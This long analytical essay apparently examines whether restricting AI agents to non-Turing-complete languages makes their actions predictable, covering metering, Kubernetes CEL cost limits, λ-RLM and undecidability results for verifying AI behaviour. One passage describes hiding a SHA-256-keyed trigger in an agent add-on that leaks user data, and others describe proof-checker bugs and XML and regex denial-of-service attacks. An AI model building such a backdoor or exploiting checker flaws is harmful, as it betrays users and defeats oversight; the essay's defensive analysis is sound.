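McBride's method can describe any Turing machine. If the machine has halted, the program returns its final state, and otherwise it requests the result from the next state. The total language still has no function that takes a machine and always returns its final answer, so this is consistent with the diagonal argument. The language can't keep answering the requests itself, but the surrounding system easily can. McBride concludes that total and partial languages can do the same things and that "the difference is in what you can promise". I find this convincing, but it makes the ban less meaningful for agents. If an agent's action language is total but the agent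 loop resumes unfinished work whenever the model requests it, only the individual actions are sure to end.

### Longer programs

Some functions also need much longer programs in a total language. Harper cites a theorem that the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967. For any total language L and any rate of growth, such as 2^(2^m), L can compute some function whose shortest program in L is longer by at least that factor than its shortest program in a Turing-complete language.

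The diagonal construction gives a short proof of a version of this. Write a Python program that contains some number m and does the following with its input i:

1. List all one-input programs in L of up to 2^(2^m) characters, shortest first, and call the number of them K.
2. If i is less than K, run program i on input i and return its output plus one.
3. Otherwise, return 0.

The result differs from the output of every listed program on at least one input, so no program in L of up to 2^(2^m) characters computes this function. A longer program in L can, by storing the first K answers in a table and returning 0 for every other input. The Python program hardly grows with m, because it only has to contain the digits of m, so we can choose an m larger than the program's whole length. If m is 2,000, a Python program of under 2,000 characters computes a function that needs more than 2^(2^2000) characters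 in L.

Nobody needs this function, and Harper acknowledges that the theorem only guarantees that a bad case exists. He worries more about ordinary programs like the one for greatest common divisors, which is painful to write in System T and runs slowly because a hidden counter goes down by ones. He explains that a program in such a language has to contain a proof that it terminates. Languages that keep the proof separate from the code avoid the slowdown, but somebody still has to write the proof.

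### When the checker is wrong

A guarantee of termination also depends on the software that checks it, as Dhall seems to show. Gabriella439's *Minimal reproduction for breaking Dhall's type system safety guarantees* is a short file meant to demonstrate "a major escape hatch". It begins to set up Hurkens' paradox, which *An Analysis of An Analysis of Girard's Paradox* (2021) explains in detail. If a type system is too permissive, the paradox produces a program whose type has no values. Such a program can't finish normally, because it would have to return a value that doesn't exist. A complete version in Dhall would therefore have broken the guarantee of termination without explicit recursion.

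But the file does not complete the paradox, which would require applying a type to itself. Dhall prevents this by sorting types into levels. The file defines a few of the ingredients and then returns an empty record, and a comment explains that the "soundness issue" is that nobody can force you to use Dhall. Gabriella439 is Gonzalez's username, and the file is dated April 1, 2022.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean, a programming language and proof checker, wrongly accepted. In effect, Lean had certified that the `step` function runs forever for some input. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to Lean's kernel, the small core program that makes the final check on every proof. The kernel failed to check some parameters of certain nested types. According to Lean's release note (Lean,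 2026), a malicious program could use this bug to get any theorem accepted, which would include a theorem that an endless loop stops. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report.

An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the proof, because Kumar used a version with a different bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before the report about Lean. De Moura still favours independent checkers, since the false proof needed separate bugs in both programs, and he reports that nanoda caught all the other kernel errors found in the later investigation. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) would rather make kernels smaller. He notes that several bugs in Rocq, another proof checker, came from building recursive functions into the kernel. Isabelle, which he helped to create, derives recursive functions from a few basic principles instead, so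 a mistake in the derivation can't produce a false theorem.

Even a correct kernel doesn't protect users from errors elsewhere. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug in how Lean extracts pieces of text, which made a nonsensical proof appear valid. For AI-written proofs, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends running tests before trusting the result. A system that runs agents' programs can also set a time limit as a backup, which stops a program even if its proof of termination is wrong.

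### Programs that should keep running

Programs that have to deliver one final answer should terminate. A configuration file can't be used until its evaluation ends, and an agent can't act while it waits for a policy decision. But web servers and monitoring agents are meant to keep running, so stopping on their own would be a failure.

Turner himself asked how anyone could write an operating system if all programs terminate. He answered by treating an operating system as a function from an endless stream of requests to an endless stream of responses. Each response should arrive after a finite amount of work, a property computer scientists call productivity. Harper makes the same distinction when he says that computing infinitely means computing "for as long as one wishes" rather than running forever.

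To guarantee productivity, Turner requires a function to deliver an item before it calls itself again. This definition of the Fibonacci numbers qualifies:

```
fibs(a, b) = a, followed by fibs(b, a + b)
```

The call fibs(0, 1) produces 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, and it reaches the thousandth number after a finite number of additions. It is harder to get the compiler to accept a program that searches for prime numbers, because the program outputs nothing while it looks for the next one. There is always another prime, but the compiler has no proof of that. Turner notes that the programmer has to build in a limit on the gap between consecutive primes.

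A monitoring agent that reads an endless log and produces output only when it finds an error isn't productive, because if no more errors occur, it will search forever without producing anything. If it instead reports "fine" or "error" after every line, and checking a line always ends, it is productive as long as new lines keep arriving. A designer can therefore write the check for each line in a total language and call it from an ordinary endless loop.

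The ban guarantees neither termination nor productivity, since a language that can only loop silently has neither property but isn't Turing-complete. Productivity can also be almost useless by itself. A program that reports "still working" after every step is productive even if it never reaches a conclusion. The operators of a monitoring agent need it to report the right things within seconds or minutes, but productivity only rules out an infinite wait.

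## How much time and memory programs use

A guarantee that a program will stop puts no limit on how long it runs or how much memory it fills. This Python code has no loops and no recursion, so it would satisfy even a strict version of the ban:

```python
def double(xs):
    return xs + xs

big = double(double(double([0])))
```

Each call joins a list to a copy of itself, so a list with one zero grows to eight zeros after three calls and 1,024 after ten. After 273 calls, the list would have 2^273 items, or about 10^82, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The code for all 273 calls takes up about two kilobytes. At eight bytes per item, a laptop with eight gigabytes of memory would run out by about the thirtieth call.

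Less than two kilobytes of code is enough to specify an enormous list. Suppose `double` makes a list twice as long, `d1` calls `double` twice, `d2` calls `d1` twice, `d3` calls `d2` twice, and so on. Then `d1` makes a list 4 times as long, `d2` 16 times and `d3` 256 times. The ninth of these one-line functions, `d9`, makes it 2^512 (about 10^154) times as long.

### The Ackermann function in Dhall

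Total languages that let functions take other functions as arguments can do much worse. The program that Gonzalez published to show how to stall Dhall's interpreter, Gabriella439's *Ackermann function in Dhall*, comes to four lines when shortened and given different names:

```
let next = λ(k : Natural) → k + 1
let boost = λ(g : Natural → Natural) → λ(k : Natural) →
      Natural/fold (k + 1) Natural g 1
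in  λ(m : Natural) → Natural/fold m (Natural → Natural) boost next
```

`Natural/fold` is Dhall's bounded loop. It takes a number of repetitions, a type, a function and a starting value, and applies the function that many times. `boost` turns a function `g` into a faster-growing one that takes a number k and applies `g` (k + 1) times, starting from 1. The last line starts with `next` and applies `boost` to it m times.

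Given a second input n, the result is n + 2 for m = 1, 2n + 3 for m = 2, and 2^(n+3) − 3 for m = 3. For m = 4, the result is 13 when n = 0 and 65,533 when n = 1. When n = 2, it is 2^65536 − 3, a number with 19,729 digits. The program builds up the result only by adding one, so reaching that number takes about that many additions. The evaluation would still end eventually, as Dhall guarantees.

Nobody needs the Ackermann function to waste a computer's time, though. The doubling program gets by with far less.

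### Why slow programs survive the ban

Kladov, writing as matklad, explains a theorem that covers nearly all slow programs. If a Turing machine computes a function, and some primitive recursive function of the input limits the number of steps it takes, then the function it computes is also primitive recursive, so a LOOP program can compute it too.

The proof is a recipe for translating the machine into LOOP:

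1. Write the machine's situation as three numbers: its state, the part of the tape on one side of the head, and the part on the other side. If the tape holds only zeros and ones, each part is a binary number whose last digit is the square nearest the head. For example, the squares 1, 0, 1, 1, going outward, become 1 + 4 + 8 = 13.
2. Write one step of the machine as arithmetic. The remainder on dividing by 2 gives the nearest square, halving and rounding down removes that square, and doubling and adding a digit puts a new one in its place. The machine has finitely many rules, so a finite list of "if" statements can choose the right one. In the halting state, nothing changes.
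3. Calculate the upper limit on the number of steps, and repeat the single step that many times.

The machine must have halted by the end of the loop, and the program can then read off its answer. For an input of size n, matklad suggests a limit of 2^(2^n), which is far more than any practical algorithm needs but is still primitive recursive.

Conversely, every LOOP program's running time has a primitive recursive upper bound. So a language with only bounded loops over numbers excludes only the functions that take longer to compute than any such bound allows. The Ackermann function is one of them. To prove this, matklad defines a series of functions that starts with A₁(x) = x + 1, where each later function applies the previous one x + 2 times. A primitive recursive function built with d levels of nesting never exceeds A_d of its largest argument, so A_x(x) eventually outgrows every primitive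 recursive function.

Supporters of the ban can use the same theorem to back the claim, made in the "Turing-traps" talk at the programming conference SPLASH (2020), that application programmers don't need Turing completeness. The ban rules out few useful functions. But if it still allows nearly every useful program, it also allows nearly every extremely slow one.

The translation can also make a fast program slow. A LOOP program can't leave a loop early, so it always repeats the loop as many times as the worst case requires. The sorting method quicksort usually needs about 20 million comparisons for a million items, but it can need roughly a trillion on an unlucky input. In LOOP, a loop with its limit set at a trillion would repeat a trillion times on every input. Languages that allow an early exit avoid this waste.

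### A billion laughs

Attackers have known for a long time that a harmless-looking format can hide a lot of work. XML, a text format for structured data, allows a document to define abbreviations, called entities, which the program reading it replaces with their full text. Entities can contain other entities. Sullivan (2009), in *XML Denial of Service Attacks and Defenses*, describes an attack in which the first entity stands for "lol", the next for ten copies of the first, the next for ten copies of that, and so on. A file of less than a kilobyte expands into a billion "lol"s and fills almost three gigabytes of memory. (The listing he prints has one level too few and yields only a hundred million.)

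This works like the doubling program, but with ten copies instead of two. XML forbids entities that refer to each other, the only thing that could make the expansion endless, so a parser that follows the rules always finishes.

Forbidding deep nesting isn't enough, because an attacker can define a single entity of 50,000 characters and refer to it 50,000 times, which turns a file of about 200 kilobytes into 2.5 gigabytes. Sullivan recommends switching the feature off where nobody needs it, and otherwise limiting how many characters entities may produce. That limit works against both attacks because both do their damage by producing too many characters.

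Entities can also fetch their text from a web address. The server at that address may never answer, or it may send the letter A forever. No rule about XML's syntax can prevent this, because it happens on somebody else's computer. Sullivan recommends a time limit and a maximum response size for these requests.

### The Cloudflare outage

On July 2, 2019, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, lost about 80 percent of its traffic. The cause was a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. Such patterns describe regular languages, the weakest class in LangSec's ranking.

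Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, reduces the faulty part of the pattern to `.*.*=.*`, which means any text, then any text again, then an equals sign, then any text. Cloudflare's search software gave as much text as possible to the first `.*`, and whenever the match failed it went back and tried another division. If the text is just twenty x's, there are 231 ways for the first two parts to match text starting from the first character. The software then tries again from later characters, and needs 4,067 steps to conclude that there is no match. Cloudflare was running the full pattern on web requests worldwide, and this took up all its processors' time.

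The pattern's language did not cause the problem. In 1968 Ken Thompson published a method that reads the text once and tracks every position in the pattern that the match could have reached. For a given pattern, its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The same expression can therefore run quickly or very slowly, depending on the software that runs it. Graham-Cumming reports that Cloudflare decided to switch to software with guaranteed running times.

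Some weeks before the outage, a Cloudflare engineer working to reduce the firewall's processor use had mistakenly removed a protection against regular expressions that used too much processor time. The tests checked whether the new rule caught the right requests, but not how long it took. Without an automatic limit, staff had to switch the firewall off themselves. This took 25 minutes, partly because the outage had locked them out of their own control panel, and traffic recovered two minutes later.

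### Metering

An automatic limit of this kind works in any language. The system that runs a program gives it a budget, deducts from the budget for every basic step, and stops the program when the budget reaches zero, so the language doesn't have to forbid loops. Ethereum's gas works this way. Some systems that run WebAssembly, a low-level format that many languages can be compiled to, also let an operator give each program a fixed amount of fuel.

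A meter must count the work each step causes. The doubling program makes only 273 calls, so a meter that counted one unit per call would allow it to run on a budget of 300. Copying a list must use more units when the list is longer, and so must multiplying very large numbers or calling a library function that does a long calculation. Memory needs a separate limit.

Operators could limit a program's running time instead of its number of steps, and often they should limit both. But a time limit stops a program at different points on fast and slow machines, while a step limit stops it at the same point on every machine. Blockchains need this consistency because thousands of computers must agree on whether a contract finished.

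The main weakness of metering is that it can stop a program partway through. Suppose an agent writes a program that raises the prices of 500 products by 3 percent, and the budget runs out after 200. The shop now has a mixture of old and new prices, and running the program again would raise the first 200 a second time. A total language doesn't prevent this, because a meter or a power failure can interrupt a total program too.

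The usual remedy is rollback. A database can treat a group of changes as a transaction, keeping all of them or restoring the previous state. Ethereum does this with contracts. If the gas runs out, it undoes the contract's changes, although the user still pays for the gas. Rollback prevents half-finished work but doesn't get the work done. Every attempt to clear the GovernMental contract's oversized table, for example, would have ended in a rollback.

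A database also can't undo a sent email or a payment that has reached another bank. A program can do all its calculations before taking actions like these. The pricing program could calculate all 500 new prices, with a meter running, and then submit them in a single update. If the shop's software can't accept them together, the program should at least send the final prices rather than an instruction to add 3 percent, so that repeating a request does no harm.

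Operators could also refuse to start a program unless its budget is sure to be large enough. They would then need to know, before the program runs, an upper limit on the time and memory it will use.

### Languages with built-in cost limits

Kladov thinks the only ways to guarantee running time are to meter the program or to make its work "obviously linear", so that it grows in direct proportion to the size of the input. Thompson's method for regular expressions comes close to the second, because it reads each character once.

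Researchers have also designed languages whose programs all run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook published one in 1992. Its main rule is that a value a loop is still building up may not control how many times another loop repeats. The LOOP program for multiplication follows this rule because its inputs X and Y set the number of repetitions, while its result Z does not. A program that starts with Y = 1 and repeatedly adds Y to itself breaks the rule, because each addition takes Y repetitions and so the growing result controls the inner loop. In Bellantoni and Cook's own system, a loop repeats once for each digit of a number, and the programs compute exactly the functions computable in polynomial time.

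Light linear logic, which the logician Jean-Yves Girard developed later in the 1990s, achieves a similar result by restricting copying. Programs can normally use a value only once. A function that copies its argument returns a result of a different type, so a loop can't feed the result back into the function to copy it again.

These guarantees concern a single program as its input grows. A program that calls `double` 273 times counts as linear-time because its running time is proportional to the length of the list it receives, even though the constant factor is 2^273. That may not matter to someone who writes one program and runs it on many inputs. But an agent writes a new program for each task, so the designer of its action language needs a limit that also accounts for the program's length.

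Hume, a research language for embedded systems, offers a choice of levels. The lowest allows little more than matching patterns in the input. Higher levels add more powerful functions, including primitive recursive ones, and the full language is Turing-complete. Programmers can choose a low level where they need tight limits on time and memory, and a higher one elsewhere. Primitive recursion is near the top of this scale, which suggests that its guarantee of termination does little to help predict time and memory use.

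### Cost limits in Kubernetes

The Common Expression Language, or CEL, shows what a practical language needs even after its designers have ruled out endless programs. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, uses it to check the settings that users submit. According to the Kubernetes documentation, each CEL program is a single expression, usually one line long. This one requires two lists to have no items in common:

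```
self.set1.all(e, !(e in self.set2))
```

CEL has no general loops, but operations like `all` go through every item of a list. A rule that checks each item of one list against a second list may have to search the whole second list each time. That takes up to 10,000 comparisons if both lists have 100 items, and up to 100 million if both have 10,000. Nesting a third list inside the other two would multiply the work again. The API server, which handles every request to change the system, evaluates these expressions itself, so a slow rule could delay everybody.

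Kubernetes therefore has two limits. Google's *Kubernetes CRD Validation Using CEL* (2023) describes the first. When somebody submits a rule, Kubernetes estimates the most computation it could need and rejects it if the estimate is too high. It usually rejects a rule only when the work grows with the square of a list's size, or faster, and the list has no declared maximum length. In most cases the author can fix the problem by declaring one. If both lists in the rule above have a maximum of 100 items, the rule gets a low estimate.

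The second limit is a meter that counts the actual cost of an expression as it runs and stops the expression if the cost is too high. *cel* (2024), a package in the Kubernetes source code, sets the limit at one million cost units (roughly 0.1 seconds) for a single expression and ten million (roughly one second) for all the expressions that apply to one resource. The units don't depend on the machine. Google writes that rules rarely reach this second limit, but a rule that goes through a very long list might. Kubernetes also added metering to its admission policies, which decide whether to accept a request. Under the change proposed in *Apply cost constraints to ValidatingAdmissionPolicy*, a policy fails if it exceeds either limit.

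CEL is the best evidence so far that restricting a language can help limit how much time and memory its programs use. Google says the estimator can work out a worst case for any CEL expression because the language isn't Turing-complete. An estimator couldn't do this for some Python programs. But the restriction wasn't enough by itself, because CEL's designers still had to build the estimator and users still have to declare the sizes of their lists.

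The estimates can also be far too high. *Exceeded your validation cost budget* (Speed, 2024), a conference talk by a Red Hat engineer, discusses fairly simple rules that Kubernetes rejected because their estimates were more than 100 times the limit. In a bug report from Red Hat, the estimator ignored the declared maximum length of fields that can hold either a number or text, so it assumed very long texts and its estimates were too high until developers corrected it. So even though CEL always has an upper limit, it rejects some harmless programs, as a conservative checker for a larger language does.

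The Linux kernel also limits how many instructions its checker will examine in a small program that a user wants to run inside the kernel.

### Fixed plans for AI models

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. A method called a recursive language model gets around this limit by storing a long document as a variable and having the model write Python code that splits it, sends the pieces to further model calls and combines the answers. The model keeps writing and running code until it marks the task as finished, and the number of calls is hard to predict.

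*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model's code with a small library of fixed operations. SPLIT cuts a text into pieces, MAP applies a function to each piece, FILTER discards pieces and REDUCE combines the results. In the paper's system, λ-RLM, the model first chooses a type of task, such as searching or counting, from a menu. Ordinary software then picks a ready-made plan and decides how many pieces to use. If a piece is still too long for the model, the plan splits it again.

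The authors prove that this always ends and that the number of model calls is

k^d + 1, where d = ⌈log_k(n/τ)⌉

Here n is the length of the document, k is the number of pieces in each split, and τ is the length of the longest piece that goes to the model. The number of rounds of splitting needed to get from n down to τ, rounded up, is d. The extra call is for choosing the type of task. The formula leaves out the final model call that some of the plans use to write the answer.

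In the paper's example, a model that can read 32,000 tokens at a time works on a 131,000-token document containing 1,000 questions. λ-RLM splits the document into five pieces of about 26,000 tokens. The model counts the questions of each type in each piece, and ordinary code adds up the counts. This takes six calls and costs an estimated $0.17. The original method cost $1.12 on the same task and gave a wrong answer, though a single example is weak evidence.

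The paper also gives an upper limit on the total computation. If combining the answers takes no computation, the total is at most nk/τ times the computation for one call on a piece of length τ. In the example this limit is 25 calls, five times as many as the system makes, because the formula leaves room for rounding. According to another theorem in the paper, splitting into two pieces always takes the least computation, but the system uses a different formula to choose k, and the paper describes two pieces as too few in one of its experiments. The call count is therefore more useful than the theorem about the best split.

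λ-RLM is based on the lambda calculus, which is Turing-complete, so it is not a success for the ban. The untyped version of that calculus, where the Y-combinator is usually used, is also Turing-complete, and there the combinator can produce endless recursion. λ-RLM stops because every split makes the pieces smaller. Programmers use this kind of decreasing measure to prove termination in any language. The proof that λ-RLM terminates also assumes that each model call ends. A model produces its answer one token at a time, so in practice operators ensure this with a meter that limits the answer's length.

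Roy and colleagues compared the two methods on four kinds of task with nine models. λ-RLM scored higher in 29 of the 36 combinations. It won all 12 with the weakest models and 11 of 12 with medium ones, but only 6 of 12 with the strongest. These are the averages over the four tasks for three of the models:

| Model | Score with free-form code | Score with λ-RLM | Time with free-form code | Time with λ-RLM |
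|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 35.7% | 229 s | 57 s |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.1% | 49.9% | 177 s | 44 s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 55.3% | 57.9% | 112 s | 35 s |

λ-RLM's largest gain came on a task that requires comparing all pairs of items. It has the model label the items and ordinary code pair them, which takes much less computation. Free-form code did best on questions about software, where the largest Llama model scored 62.1 percent with it and 55.7 percent with λ-RLM. According to the authors, strong models could write strategies for these questions that the fixed library can't express, such as going back to reread a file. But there were only 23 such questions, so the gap of about six points amounts to one or two questions.

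Weak models gain a lot from λ-RLM because they no longer have to write working code. The models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones write much better code, so λ-RLM's advantage in accuracy may well have shrunk. Its advantage in predictability doesn't depend on how well the model writes code, but its run times still varied. The slowest run took 4.3 times as long as the fastest, compared with 8.9 times for free-form code. Limiting the calls in each run also doesn't cap the total bill if an agent loop keeps starting new runs.

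## What can be decided about a program's behaviour

A program can stop on time and stay within its memory limit but still delete the wrong database. Valevski's argument for a ban depends on the premise that a machine can predict the behaviour of every program written in a language that is not Turing-complete. The undecidable question about context-free grammars already counts against this premise. Grammars only describe data, but the premise also fails for programs, even those without loops.

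### A sum of three cubes

This Python function accepts any three whole numbers, which may be negative or zero:

```python
def handle(x, y, z):
    if x*x*x + y*y*y + z*z*z == 114:
        delete_database()
```

The function does six multiplications, two additions and one comparison, and the result determines whether it deletes the database. It could be written in a language with only arithmetic, comparisons, `if` and calls to a few tools, which computes far less than LOOP does. But to determine whether the function can ever delete the database, a checker would have to establish whether three integer cubes can add up to 114, which nobody knows.

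The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 114 was still open in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Finding three integer cubes that sum to 114* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Sum of Three Cubes* sets it as a task for AI systems. Mehta (2026), in *A distributed, verifiable search for x³ + y³ + z³ = 114*, describes a volunteer search and claims no solution. An answer could come at any time, though. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts 32 of the 100 most-studied open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. If somebody solves this one, a critic of the ban can switch to another number, since mathematicians had still not settled six others below 1,000 in 2020.

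The question is easy for some numbers. Every cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, so a sum of three cubes never leaves a remainder of 4 or 5. Since 113 leaves 5, `handle` would be harmless with 113 in place of 114, and a checker could prove this in a few lines.

A version with 42 is dangerous, but until 2019 nobody could have shown it. Booker and Sutherland (2020), in *On a question of Mordell*, give this solution:

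(−80,538,738,812,075,974)³ + 80,435,758,145,817,515³ + 12,602,123,297,335,631³ = 42

Ordinary testing would never have found this solution to x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. There are about 10^52 triples of integers with up to 17 digits, and only six of them are this solution, one for each order of its three numbers. Booker and Sutherland needed algebra to make the search feasible. Since x³ + y³ is always a multiple of x + y, 42 − z³ must be one too. They went through possible values of x + y and, for each, tried only the values of z that met this condition. Even so, they used a network of 500,000 volunteers' computers.

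The same method has ruled out every solution for 114 in which the smallest of the three numbers, ignoring signs, is at most 10^17. This is weak evidence that `handle` is safe, but the function can probably delete the database, because mathematicians widely conjecture that every number has infinitely many solutions unless the remainder rule excludes it. Epoch AI very roughly estimates an even chance that the first solution has numbers below about 4 × 10^23.

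### Why no checker can handle every equation

A single unsolved equation might only mean that mathematicians need more time. A theorem that Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 rules out a general method. For every Turing machine M, there is a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients such that, for every input n,

M halts on n exactly when p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 for some whole numbers x₁, …, xₖ.

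An algorithm can compute p from M's table of rules. Roughly, the unknowns encode a complete record of M's run, and p equals zero only if every step in the record follows from the one before. An algorithm that could always tell whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers would therefore solve the halting problem.

Anyone can put such a polynomial into the condition of a function like `handle`. The function always stops, because it does a fixed list of multiplications and additions. But it can delete the database if and only if M halts on n, so no checker can decide for every function of this kind whether it is safe. Unlike Rice's theorem, this result doesn't need a Turing-complete language.

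The equations don't have to be complicated. Weisstein, in *Diophantine Equation--4th Powers*, notes that no general algorithm exists even for equations of degree four, though they may need many unknowns. One can reduce any polynomial equation to this degree by naming its intermediate results. With a, b and c for the squares of x, y and z, the equation for 114 becomes

(a − x²)² + (b − y²)² + (c − z²)² + (ax + by + cz − 114)² = 0.

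A sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so this equation has a solution exactly when the original does. Algorithms can decide whether any equation of degree one or two has a solution. For cubic equations with three or more unknowns, Epoch AI reports that nobody has found an algorithm or proved that there isn't one.

If a program is guaranteed to stop, a checker can find out what it does on a particular input by running it on that input in a sealed copy of the system. An arbitrary Python program might never stop, so this is a real advantage of total languages. But an agent's programs usually depend on data that the checker doesn't have yet, such as the rows a database will return or the text of a web page. An add-on or a policy also has to behave well on every input it will ever receive.

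### Comparing two programs

Suppose an agent rewrites an approved program to make it faster, and its operators want to know whether the new version always gives the same answers. For programs in LOOP, whether a checker can decide this depends on how deeply the loops are nested.

Dennis Tsichritzis proved in 1970 that equivalence is decidable for LOOP programs with no loop inside another. Such programs can add, multiply by a fixed number and find remainders after dividing by a fixed number, but they can't multiply two inputs together. Everything they compute can be described with addition alone, and logicians have had a decision procedure for statements about addition since 1929.

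Meyer and Ritchie showed that equivalence becomes undecidable when programs can put one loop inside another. The theorem about polynomials gives a short proof. Two nested loops are enough to multiply, as in the earlier example, so a LOOP program can calculate both sides of a polynomial equation and output 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The equation has no solution exactly when this program is equivalent to one that always outputs 0.

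Both kinds of program always stop, and a language limited to either kind is not Turing-complete. A designer who wanted equivalence to be decidable would therefore have to forbid nested loops and anything else that multiplies two inputs, which is a much stricter limit than a ban on Turing completeness.

### Numbers of fixed size

All of this assumes that numbers can be arbitrarily large, as in Python. If every number has a fixed size, a function like `handle` has finitely many possible inputs, and a checker can in principle try them all.

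Limiting the size of numbers can also change the answer. In many languages, a number that gets too large wraps round, like a mileage counter returning to zero. With numbers from 0 to 255, the sum 1³ + 209³ + 0³ is 9,129,330, which wraps round to 114. A similar solution exists for 64-bit numbers, because every odd number has a cube root in wraparound arithmetic. So a 64-bit version of `handle` that wraps is certainly dangerous. If the language instead stops a program whenever a number gets too large, each cube has to fit into 64 bits, so x, y and z can't go much beyond two million in either direction. Searches for 114 covered that range long ago and found no solution, so this version is certainly safe.

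Usually no such shortcut exists, and a finite search can then take too long to be useful. Three 64-bit numbers, for example, have 2^192 possible combinations, or about 6 × 10^57. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 10^32 years to try them all.

An attacker can hide a trigger in an agent's add-on by choosing a secret 32-character code, applying the standard hash function SHA-256 to it, and storing only the result in the program. The add-on hashes part of each message it receives and leaks the user's data if the result matches. The program needs no open-ended loops, because SHA-256 does a fixed amount of work on a short input. There are about 10^63 possible codes, and no published method recovers one much faster than guessing. Whether a trigger exists is therefore a decidable question, but in practice only the attacker can answer it.

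### Harm and halting

Alfonseca and colleagues applied the halting problem to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). Their proof is essentially the earlier one about deleting a file, except that the program harms people once the simulated machine halts. So no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it is harmful.

The proof does not depend on intelligence, and would still work if a short script replaced the superintelligence. It also does not show that any particular AI system is impossible to check. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, had already reached a similar result from Rice's theorem and was explicit about this limit. He models an agent as a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far. No automatic procedure can verify for every such agent that it always follows a given set of rules,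 but a person may still be able to prove it for one agent. The proof is easy for an agent that never does anything. For more useful agents, Jilk worries about the labour, because developers would have to redo the proof after every code change.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) reply to these results in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI system, and propose building systems from components that have the desired property, joined in ways that preserve it. Above all, they want the system to always halt. They argue that once halting is guaranteed, other properties, including alignment, become decidable. They represent alignment by a "judge" function that takes an input and the system's output and approves or disapproves. The journal version (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) is titled *Machines that halt resolve the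 undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

But `handle` consists entirely of components that halt. If the judge rejects deleting the database, then deciding whether `handle` is aligned means deciding whether three cubes can add up to 114, and the general version of that question is undecidable. The argument works for Melo and colleagues' main example, a neural network, because they also assume that the input has a fixed length. With an input of L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output. A prompt of 1,000 characters at eight bits each would require about 10^2408 runs.

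The authors acknowledge that checking may be intractable and suggest that designers limit the number of steps to something like 2^80. At a billion steps a second, that many would take about 38 million years.

A program built from components that were each approved as harmless can still do harm. Reading a password and sending a message may each be harmless, but a program that does one after the other can leak the password. Halting is easier to guarantee, because a finite sequence of operations that each stop will also stop.

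Melo and colleagues also propose a much more practical approach, in which the judge checks the system's output before it takes effect and a harmless default replaces any output the judge rejects. This filter doesn't require anyone to solve an equation about cubes. It lets `handle` do its arithmetic and blocks the call if the function then tries to delete the database. Jilk describes a similar device, which he calls a "deontological governor", and points out that developers don't have to prove it correct again whenever the agent changes.

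A filter needs an output to examine, so each run has to end, but a time limit ensures that in any language. The filter also needs rules that a machine can apply to a single action, such as "Don't delete this database". Jilk observes that "Don't create another agent that will break the rules" isn't such a rule, because applying it would require predicting everything the new agent might do.

A language model with a limit on answer length always halts, but an agent loop that keeps calling it may not. A judge that approves each answer separately may also miss harm that builds up over many answers. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. This ensures that the agent stops, but the judge would still have to examine the whole sequence of actions.

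### Evidence that a program will never misbehave

A recent paper examines which facts about programs anyone can confirm at all. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs in a Turing-complete language and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each may run. Every verdict has to come with a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He considers three rules, and asks for each whether some system of certificates could cover every violation, and whether one could cover every program that complies:

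| Rule | Certificates for every violation? | Certificates for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| It publishes the same report whichever of two secrets it receives | No | No |
| It eventually answers every request | No | No |

Violations of the first rule are easy to certify. If a program performs the forbidden action at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is the certificate, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that many steps.

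To show that compliance is different, Pérez-Acle uses Alfonseca and colleagues' construction, a program that simulates a given machine and performs the forbidden action if the machine halts. The program complies exactly when the machine runs forever. If every compliant program had a certificate, one could solve the halting problem by running the machine while searching for one, since eventually either the machine would halt or the search would find a certificate.

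Even violations of the rule about secrets can go undetected. A program might publish a zero immediately if it receives the first secret, but if it receives the second, simulate a machine and publish a zero only if the machine halts. If the machine runs forever, the report for the first secret contains a zero and the report for the second stays empty, so the program breaks the rule. But an observer who has waited a year still can't tell whether the second report will stay empty or the zero is yet to come.

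For the rule about answering requests, neither violations nor compliance have certificates. A program that answers each request only after simulating some machine until it halts breaks the rule exactly when that machine never halts. A program like the earlier one with HANG, which answers request number n unless some machine halts within n steps, follows the rule exactly when that machine never halts, so no number of answered requests proves that it will answer the next one.

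Pérez-Acle also works out exactly which rules about visible behaviour have certificates for every compliant program. They are the rules for which a finite record of what a compliant program did is enough to show that it complies, whatever else the program does. An example is "contacts the audit service when it receives input 0". He advises people who write rules for AI systems to phrase them in this way if they want certificates. However, such a rule does not stop a program from contacting the audit service and then deleting the database.

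When a program finishes running on a given input, it leaves a finite record that can be checked for a forbidden action. If the action is not in the record, the program will never perform it on that input. In a total language, every program finishes on every input, so this check works for any single input, but checking a rule about all inputs this way would require infinitely many runs.

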